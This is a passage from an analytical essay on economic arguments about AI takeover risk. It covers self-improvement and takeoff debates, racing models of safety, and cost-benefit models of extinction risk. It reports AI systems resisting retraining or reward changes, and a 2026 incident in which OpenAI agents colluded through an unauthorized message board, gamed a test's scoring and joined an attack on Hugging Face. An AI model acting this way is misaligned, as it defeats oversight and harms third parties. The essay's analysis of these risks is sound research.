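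But an AI doesn't start out powerful. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialized goals, and that to gain power it must build one that specializes in gaining power. That specialist would be more powerful than the paperclip AI and have different goals. It would take the paperclip AI's resources too, leaving it with no paperclips. A superintelligent AI would foresee this and never build the specialist. It would still build research assistants, since they can't seize anything, and it would get its metal by trading. So the AI faces the same control problem with its creations as people do with theirs, which stops it from becoming dangerous.

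The argument is clever, and it is a rare case of an economist modeling an AI with aims, but it relies heavily on the specialist being certain to betray the AI that builds it. Suppose the AI could make 100 million paperclips a year through trade and 10 trillion if it controlled everything. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should build the specialist as long as the chance of loyalty is more than one in 100,000. An AI might well have better odds than that, because it could study its own code closely or assign the job to a copy of itself, which would start out with the same goal.

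Gans considers whether an AI might be better than people at programming loyal successors and sees no clear reason to think so. He is more troubled by a possible integrated AI, which would improve itself while keeping its original goal. In that case, he writes, the control problem returns. He presents the paper as a set of conditions that might give some assurance, and says it is not really a call for complacency. His result also doesn't cover people who build a power-seeking AI on purpose, such as for an army. AI companies already know about the control problem and keep building stronger systems, so knowing about it evidently doesn't always stop developers.

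Gans's other argument is that people won't threaten an AI they find valuable, but people can value AI in general and still retrain or retire a particular model, as companies regularly do when they have a better one. The fighting example also shows that people's usefulness to an AI matters too, because the AI's decision to trade with them or take from them would depend on it.

### Would a smarter AI prefer peace?

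Smith expects an AI that could fully control the physical world to understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. His evidence is that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. That may be true, but conflict theory suggests a reason that wouldn't extend to AI. Rich countries have a lot to lose from wars with each other and a lot to gain from trade. They have behaved much worse toward people who couldn't fight back. Smith himself compares a robot takeover to the European settlement of the Americas, and the settlers came from some of the richest and most technically advanced societies of their time. Human peacefulness may also come partly from sympathy, which even a very intelligent AI could lack.

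Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, compares people who try to predict a superintelligence to ants wondering what humans would one day do to their anthills, but he ventures a prediction anyway. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), he asks why such an AI would want all the world's land, water and energy. Economists usually assume that people would always like a little more of something, which they call local nonsatiation. An AI that could rewrite its own goals could instead make itself perfectly content with what it has and become a "harmless stoner". Smith suggests that developers might give fairly smart AIs this ability.

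An AI that can change its goal may not want to. If it wants to cure cancer, it would judge the change by that goal, and it would cure nobody by making itself content with nothing. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that made them happy but indifferent to their children. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention that an AI might act strategically to stop people from rewriting its reward, which is the opposite of what Smith expects. A reward-seeking AI, the kind that OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for, is more likely to make itself content, since it might give itself a perfect score. But it would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking the score away. Bostrom makes a related point, which Gans repeats, that an AI with a limited goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, might use unlimited resources to check that it had counted correctly.

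Commercial pressure also works against contentment. No company would keep paying for an AI that had stopped pursuing its tasks. Developers would retrain or replace it, so the systems left in use would be those that kept pursuing theirs.

Smith also points out that people in rich societies increasingly spend on services instead of goods, so they put less strain on natural resources as they get richer. An AI might not do the same, because almost anything it does takes computing power, which requires electricity and chips. His most practical suggestion is to reduce the competition by developing outer space, which is far less hostile to robots and computers than to people. In the fighting example, this would make people's resources less worth taking. It would help most while attacking people was still risky for an AI. Once an AI could take the Earth's resources with little risk or effort, having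 more in space would give it no reason to leave them alone.

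## Would competition stop any one AI system or company from dominating?

Many economists find it reassuring that an AI that tried to seize people's resources would have to get past other AIs too. High profits attract rivals, who copy what works and hire the leader's staff, so a leading company rarely stays far ahead for long. If AI follows that pattern, nobody will gain a decisive advantage. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in a 2013 Econlib post that superintelligence, if it ever came, would come in a "gradual and decentralized manner", with no dramatic advantage for whoever got there first. Smith wrote in 2026 that no AI company seemed to have had a monopoly, even briefly.

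### Hanson's case for many small gains

Hanson has defended this view for longer than anyone. In 2008 he debated Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it went from being too weak to notice to being able to take over the world within weeks. He called this "foom". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries.

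Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought AI designs were so varied that one system's knowledge would be useless to another. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many styles and then converge on a standard. Groups that share improvements usually beat those that start from scratch, and leaks keep the leaders from getting far ahead. Developments since then have mostly supported Hanson on this point. The leading companies train similar models on much the same human writing, and a rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which suggests that knowledge does spread between companies.

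Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he asked how one small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world put together. He compared Bostrom's scenario to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine after hearing that "industry" was coming, with a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square. Hanson argued that a system good at many things needs thousands of good parts, so a much better system needs better versions of most of them. Better software does help programmers write better software, but if outsiders get nearly the same help, the project gains little on them. It could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for its growth.

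Hanson's main evidence is that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. A field is "lumpy" if a few big discoveries matter most, and in such a field one team could leap ahead. Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a sign of lumpiness in AI. The program learned Go by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of the game, and became stronger than its predecessors. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias in 2018 that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed looking at citations instead. If we divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, the distribution looks almost the same in most disciplines, and he expected recent AI research to fit the pattern.

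Two objections weaken the citation test. Hanson himself noted that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case a field with enormous breakthroughs would look like any other. A reader of the post pointed out that none of the many small steps toward the atomic bomb caused a nuclear explosion, but together they took the yield from nothing to about 20,000 tons of TNT. So even if every innovation is small, the resulting abilities can arrive suddenly.

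In a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that AI would eventually make the world economy double every few months. He expected some AI ventures to escape their owners' control, much as generals sometimes stage coups, but thought humanity would be fine as long as each venture was a small part of the world. In his view, one AI could overpower everyone only if its makers kept a key innovation from all their rivals, and if the AI managed its own vast operations, had its own goals and hid the harmful ones from testers. Hanson accepts that farming and industry may each have started from one innovation, but says that large parts of the world then took off together. This understates how unevenly industry spread in the nineteenth century, when a few industrial countries used their lead to conquer much of the rest of the world.

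*How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, compares the fear of one dominant AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. According to the post, that didn't happen because a firm gains by doing a job itself only when the job is hard to buy from someone else or needs close coordination with the firm's main business. But firms also stay small because managers can keep track of only so much. An AI that could supervise a million copies of itself would not have that problem, so the size of today's firms may be a poor guide to how large an AI system or company could grow.

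### Bostrom's case for a growing lead

In Bostrom's account, the speed of progress depends on two things:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the AI. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI starts to do most of this work itself, so every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to this part of his book, explains that he also expects the AI to become easier to improve. He therefore considers a takeoff lasting between minutes and years more likely than one lasting decades. He thinks the first project to take off would probably finish before the next one started, because the gaps between projects might be years long, like those between different countries' first nuclear weapons.

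Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, pointed out that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must then be improving about as fast as the leader. So the leader would probably be only a little ahead when it reached the crossover. Whether a small lead is enough to dominate depends on what happens after the crossover.

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. Now suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

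| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage at a constant pace | Leader's advantage if progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 18 | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| 24 | 2 times | 9 times |
| 27 | 2 times | 30 times |
| 29 | 2 times | 420 times |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but in the accelerating case, more and more progress happens in six months. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace, which implies that a six-month lead there now equals about a year of progress at the old pace. Under this calculation, the leader would become infinitely capable at month 30, so a shortage of chips or something else would have to interrupt the acceleration, perhaps long before the advantage reached 420.

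The table also assumes that the follower never catches up. If leaks and imitation kept it only one month behind, the leader would be 1.6 times as capable at month 24 and about 9 times as capable at month 29. Hanson's argument therefore requires rivals to copy each other faster as progress speeds up. A thief can copy a finished model quickly, but a rival that lacks the chips to run it needs a data center, which takes much longer to build.

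### How big a lead is decisive?

Grace's readers also discussed how much better a project would have to be to dominate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, observed that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still produce only $10 trillion, a modest share of world output. This was a strong point in 2014, but a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same figure.

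Output may be the wrong measure, though. Another reader argued that to dominate, a project would only need to be stronger than the world's armies, or good enough at stealing what others produce. Christiano doubted this because he thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to seize everyone else's. His answer is persuasive if the government acts in time and doesn't depend on the company for its own defense.

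The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a favorite example of a decisive advantage. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Skeptics replied that the Spanish had help from epidemics and thousands of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, answered that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a war. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he uses other historical cases to argue that one project could come to dominate even if AI never improves in a sudden jump. The Spanish conquests show that a small, advanced group can defeat a large population. But the Spanish were decades or centuries ahead in weapons, and a six-month lead in AI would match that only if progress had become extremely fast.

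### The market in 2026

Leads between AI companies have been short so far. In AISI's hacking tests, an Anthropic model was the first to finish an easy network, and within eight months two OpenAI models could finish a much harder one. The open-weight models that AISI tested were only four to seven months behind closed ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. If progress continues at a steady pace, a market like this would be hard for anyone to dominate.

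The supply of computing power is far more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A newcomer can download a good model for free but still has to buy or rent the computing power to run it. Shared suppliers may help the leading companies keep up with each other, since they can all buy similar chips. They also give governments a way to cut rivals off, and a country that did so could lengthen its own lead.

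It is also hard to know how close the companies are, because outsiders mostly compare released models. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, which it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. A company with a better unreleased model can use it to build the next one before competitors have seen the first. Rivals have unreleased models too, so the true gaps may still be small, but similar performance among released models is not good evidence of that.

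### Rivals that fail together

Smith expects that people will be able to use one AI to repair the damage done by another, but he admits that the AIs might collude. They could also share the same flaw. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of building an AI that turns on its users. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five AIs go wrong is 1 in 100,000. If the cause is a training method that all five companies use, that chance could be close to 10%. Competition also makes it more likely that at least one AI goes wrong. With five independent companies, the chance is 41%. This might do little harm if the other four can undo the damage, but one AI would be enough to release a deadly virus.

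Hanson argued in 2008 that AIs would not exterminate people, because doing so would threaten the laws and property rights that keep peace among the AIs themselves. Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of the legal system while keeping it for themselves. Economists know that cartels tend to break down because each member can gain by cheating on the others. Yudkowsky thought AIs would be better at preventing such cheating, since an AI could inspect the code of the systems it dealt with. Hanson had similarly suggested in the same exchange that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove they would keep a promise.

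In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a security test used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt (2026) summarizes. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. Some agents gave up their own attempts so that they could gather information for the others, although selfish members of a group would usually leave that sacrifice to someone else. The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to want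 to deceive people.

Most of the activity came from a single unreleased OpenAI model, and only about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The attack therefore doesn't show that competing companies' AIs would cooperate. It does show that having many separate agents is no protection if they are copies of the same model. If a few companies' models come to do most of the world's work, billions of agents may provide only a handful of independent checks on any one of them.

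### When competition causes the danger

A company that makes its AI more capable keeps most of the profit, while the benefits of preventing a catastrophe go to everyone, including its rivals. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, uses this difference to explain why markets produce too little safety in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected damage, 1% of which would fall on the company. The company would spend $2 billion to save itself $1 billion, so it won't take the precaution, even though doing so would prevent $100 billion of damage overall. Companies have a commercial reason to make AI reliable, since customers avoid products that delete their files. That reason is much weaker for rare disasters, because customers can't observe them when choosing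 a product.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models companies as n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

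In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

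More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher μ raises safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. With μ set to 1, the model gives the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
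| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. With more information, a weak team may see that it must take risks to win, or a strong team may see that a rival is close. More teams nearly always mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win when they have many rivals.

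When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead can take every precaution. This is a problem for anyone who relies on competition for safety, because the imitation that keeps any one company from dominating also shrinks the leader's lead, and with it the leader's safety level.

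Nobody has measured e or μ for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome. Hanson would reject that assumption, and without it companies would lose less by coming second. But they would still have a reason to skimp on safety as long as being first was valuable and others bore much of the damage.

Real companies don't behave as recklessly as the model's worst cases. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. But companies do describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that, according to Willison, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Axios reports that the signatories said no company could slow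 down alone. Signing a statement takes little effort, but the signatories included the people in charge of the research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of them. He wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

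Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a different remedy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He also considered a tight race the greatest danger, and wanted democracies to stay well ahead of China so that they could use some of their lead to work on safety. The racing model partly supports him, because in it a longer lead makes the leader more careful. But he also expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so his plan reduces the risk of a careless race by accepting the risk that one side dominates. An agreement to slow every company at once would avoid that choice, if governments could write and enforce one.

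## What does economics itself say about small chances of disaster?

Slowing AI down or spending more on safety has a definite cost, while the disaster it is meant to prevent might not happen anyway. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly in work on climate change and public health. Much of that work supports paying a lot to avoid small chances of disaster, and a few economists have reached similar conclusions about AI.

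Economists usually judge a policy by the welfare it produces, added up over time:

welfare = sum over all future years of (discount factor × utility of consumption × S)

The discount factor gives later years less weight. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh also includes a survival term, S, which equals one while humanity exists and zero afterwards. Extinction therefore removes every later year from the sum, whereas a recession lowers consumption for a few years. Leigh thinks economists have neglected extinction because their tools suit small changes and disasters from which people recover.

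Utility measures how much people benefit from what they consume, and it depends on a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, a case economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. When it is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so people have less reason to gamble on becoming very rich.

### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be. He proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The argument has four steps.

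1. Limited data make extreme outcomes more likely than they seem. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve. If scientists knew its width, they would put the chance of a result five standard deviations below average at about 1 in 3.5 million. If they had to estimate the width from ten observations, they should put it at about 1 in 3,700, because the true curve may be wider than it looks. A distribution has a "fat tail" if the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks this slowly, more slowly than exponentially.
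2. A dollar is worth more to people who have lost more. When risk aversion is 2, it is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth.
3. The value of a dollar eventually rises faster than the chance of disaster falls. Imagine a series of disasters, each leaving people with a tenth of what the previous one would have left. The value of a dollar rises 100-fold at every step. If the chance falls with the tenth power of the number of steps, it falls about 1,000-fold between the first and second steps, 58-fold between the second and third, and less than 3-fold between the ninth and tenth.
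4. The sum of chance times value is therefore infinite, and society should give up any amount today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

The proof works for any finite amount of data and for any risk aversion that stays above zero. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and he removed it by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which people die. If society values its survival at 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption; at 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. The answer is then finite, but it can be enormous and depends on a minimum that nobody knows.

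Weitzman argued that, other things being equal, a risk-averse society should give extreme losses more weight the less anyone knows about their probability. Commentators often do the reverse and dismiss a danger because its probability is too speculative.

### Replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus, whose own climate models rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, replied within months in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus thinks the right response to a possible disaster also depends on whether society can use new knowledge to prevent it. That gives more reason for optimism about slow dangers such as warming than about a sudden loss of control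 over AI.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck objects to the second step. If a dollar can become infinitely valuable, fat tails imply that society should sacrifice close to 100% of GDP to reduce emissions. He thinks unlimited value makes little sense, and the extreme conclusion disappears once there is a limit. Weitzman had anticipated this reply. A limit replaces infinity with a number that may still be very large and depends on where the economist sets the limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about these basic ideas than about the technical details.

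The evidence from climate models is mixed. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on three of them. Two did not support it, and the third did so only when the distant future carried a lot of weight. Their meta-analysis could not rule out the theorem.

For AI, the theorem is better evidence that uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring a risk than that society should spend any amount to avoid it. Extinction would be a finite loss to the people alive today, because each of them has only one life, so the economists who study AI risk don't need the theorem.

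### Several catastrophes at once

Efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe also compete for money with efforts to prevent other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in a 2015 paper, *Averting Catastrophes*, that society can't decide which disasters to prevent by considering each one separately. Preventing all of them may not be worth the cost, even if preventing each one on its own would be.

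Suppose, for example, that risk aversion is 2 and society faces two threats. Ending either one is worth as much as doubling everyone's consumption, and ending both is worth as much as tripling it. Each project costs 40% of consumption. If people's welfare starts at 100, ending one threat raises it to 200 × 0.6 = 120, but ending both raises it only to 300 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 108. Society should therefore end one threat and live with the other, although either project would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. The second project adds as much benefit as the first, but its cost hurts people more because paying for the first has already made them poorer.

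The interaction matters only when the projects are large. If ending each threat cost 1% of consumption, society should clearly end both. Martin and Pindyck's result is therefore a poor reason to oppose spending 1% of GDP on AI safety, though it is a good reason to doubt anyone who wants to spend half of GDP on it without considering pandemics.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. He uses these utility functions:

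u(c) = ū + log c, if risk aversion γ is 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ is any other number

Here c is consumption, with today's level set to one. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. Jones chooses ū to match how Americans value their lives. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Society should keep using the AI as long as

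yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side starts at 6% and the right side is 10%, so society should begin. As people get richer, they value their lives more, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
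|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With log utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times as rich. When risk aversion (γ) is 2 or more, it should accept very little risk, because utility then has an upper limit. When γ is 2, the limit in Jones's model is 7 and an average American already has a utility of 6, so even infinite wealth could make life only a sixth better.

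If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, whatever its risk aversion, because 2% times six is 12%, which is more than 10%. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

Under his rule, economists who expect little growth from AI should tolerate less danger from it. The highest acceptable yearly risk is a sixth of the growth that AI brings, or about 1.7% if AI brings ten percentage points and about 0.17% if it brings only one. AI can be dangerous long before most firms have adopted it, so an AI that hasn't sped up growth could still be powerful enough to kill everyone.

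Jones also considers a one-time risk that people face when they adopt the AI. If their risk aversion is 2, they should accept a chance of extinction of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and up to 7.1% for infinite consumption. With log utility, which means a risk aversion of 1, they should accept any risk short of certain death for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a risk aversion above 1.

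### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner reach a much lower limit. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with an AI takeover that raises growth to 30% a year if the AI has good goals. In their preferred case, with risk aversion of 1.5, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were eventually certain, the takeover would be worthwhile only if extinction came at least 196 years later.

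The 0.28% figure depends on an implausibly low subsistence level. Utility in their model depends on how far people are above subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would mean someone could live on about a dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If we set subsistence so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, their equations give a limit of about 16%. The value of a year of life therefore matters as much here as the choice of risk aversion, which gets most of the attention in this literature.

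Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people would pay to make AI safe, using log utility, which places a much lower value on life in their model. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. Consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year, so giving up that much would put them only about seven years behind. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, they would give up about a quarter of their consumption.

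They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that it spent $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but 1% of American GDP would be several thousand times the 2020 figure.

### What is a 1% risk worth?

Governments routinely put a price on small risks of death. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. American agencies use figures of around $10 million or more to decide, for example, whether a road safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life, which few people would give up for $10 million.

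Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same figure to AI:

1% risk of death × $10 million = $100,000 per person

American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so Americans should be willing to pay more than a year's output to remove a 1% risk. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5–10% of income each year. The calculation counts only people alive today. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

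The $100,000 would pay for removing the risk entirely, which no one can do. Jones therefore builds a model in which spending removes only part of the risk. In his main case, the risk over the next decade is 1%. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and no amount of money could remove more than half. Even so, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

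| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. In 65% of the runs, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average was 8.1%. In 33% of the runs, it should spend nothing.

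Those shares depend on the range of risks Jones allowed, 0% to 2%. In his main case, the best amount to spend falls to zero once the risk over the decade is below roughly 0.25%. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.4% a decade, enough to justify some spending. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, which would justify none. Jones's result should therefore persuade people who already accept something like the experts' estimate, but not the superforecasters.

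The best amount to spend is zero in some cases partly because of a pessimistic assumption about how much the first dollars reduce risk. In the main case, spending 1% of a year's GDP, about $290 billion, removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. If the first few billion dollars were much more effective than that, some spending would be worthwhile at far lower levels of risk.

### Why don't commentators use these results?

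Nobody seems to have studied this, but several explanations are plausible. The work is recent, and Jones's first paper appeared in a journal only in December 2024. The results also depend heavily on risk aversion, so a commentator can use the same paper to support racing ahead or stopping. Finally, numbers such as 87.5% of consumption make a model look broken, even when the explanation is fairly simple.

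The most important reason is probably that the models assume a probability of disaster instead of estimating it. A model that assumes a 1% risk is of no use to someone who thinks the risk is negligible. Cowen's case for going ahead, for instance, relies on the claims that every specific scenario is unlikely and that there is no safe alternative, and none of these models tests either claim.

Leigh argues that societies neglect extinction because a single voter has little reason to learn about a risk that one person can hardly influence, and because people don't notice successful prevention when nothing happens. Commentators also have little reason to write about extinction, since they can't expect readers to care or events to show who was right, as they can with jobs or inflation.

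### Do the objections hold at 1%?

A common objection is that this reasoning could justify anything, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad enough disaster seems to outweigh every ordinary concern. Philosophers call the extreme version "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary unarmed thief who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) discusses whether worrying about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging.

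For the roughly 340 million Americans, a 1% risk of extinction means 3.4 million expected deaths. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, a $1 billion safety program pays for itself by preventing 100 of those deaths, which means reducing the risk by one part in 34,000. If the risk is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is 0.34, so even eliminating it would be worth only $3.4 million, or one cent per person. The objection therefore doesn't work against Jones's calculation, but it is a serious problem for arguments that count trillions of possible future people, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing trillions of lives means thousands of expected deaths.

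The probabilities are guesses, and near a threshold, a small difference in the guess can change the recommendation. In Jones's first model with log utility, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and never to use it if the risk is 2%. But a decision to spend nothing also relies on a guess that the risk is low enough to ignore. A 1% estimate doesn't require much confidence in catastrophe. An economist who is 90% sure that AI can't cause extinction, and who would put the risk at 10% otherwise, has an overall estimate of 1%. This arithmetic doesn't show that anyone can defend such numbers for an event with no precedent.

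A stronger objection is that the spending might not help, and this applies fully at 1%. Spending 1% of American GDP for ten years would cost about $2.9 trillion and, by the same arithmetic, would have to remove about 8.5% of the risk to be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether it would, and there may not be enough good projects to absorb $290 billion a year. The objection is much weaker against spending a few billion dollars, which would have to remove only about a ten-thousandth of the risk.

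Delay can also lead to more deaths. Jones considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. With risk aversion of 2, the acceptable one-time risk then rises from 4.9% to 29%. In his model, extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value, so longer lives can compensate for a much larger risk of death.

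That calculation compares having AI now with never having it, but most proposals are for a delay. In Jones's example, each year of delay would result in the deaths of 0.5% of the population. Counting lives alone, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least half a percentage point. If the total risk is 10%, the delay has to remove a twentieth of it, which seems possible. If the total risk is 1%, the delay has to remove half of it, which would be difficult. This comparison somewhat understates the case for delay, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would also kill everyone who is young. It also assumes medical progress on a scale that nobody can guarantee. Even so, at a risk of 1%, the case for spending money on safety is considerably stronger than the case for a long pause.

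## Must an unprecedented risk have a track record or a formal model?

The spending calculations by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner take the probability of disaster as an input. Many economists won't accept a figure without either a record of similar events or a published model that produces it. They have good reason to be strict, because confident predictions of ruin have often failed.

### The bet over five metals

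In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He also thought a growing population would use up the planet's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon expected the opposite, because scarcity gives people a reason to find new supplies and substitutes. As Voronoi recounts, Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet in an academic journal and let him choose the resources.

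Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Marketplace (2025), Ehrlich would win if the metals' inflation-adjusted prices were higher in September 1990 than in September 1980, and Simon would win if they were lower. The loser would pay the difference. According to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, the world's population grew by 850 million during the decade, yet the average real price fell by 36%. To keep up with inflation, the $1,000 basket would have had to cost nearly $1,600 in 1990. It cost $576.07 less than that, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for that amount.

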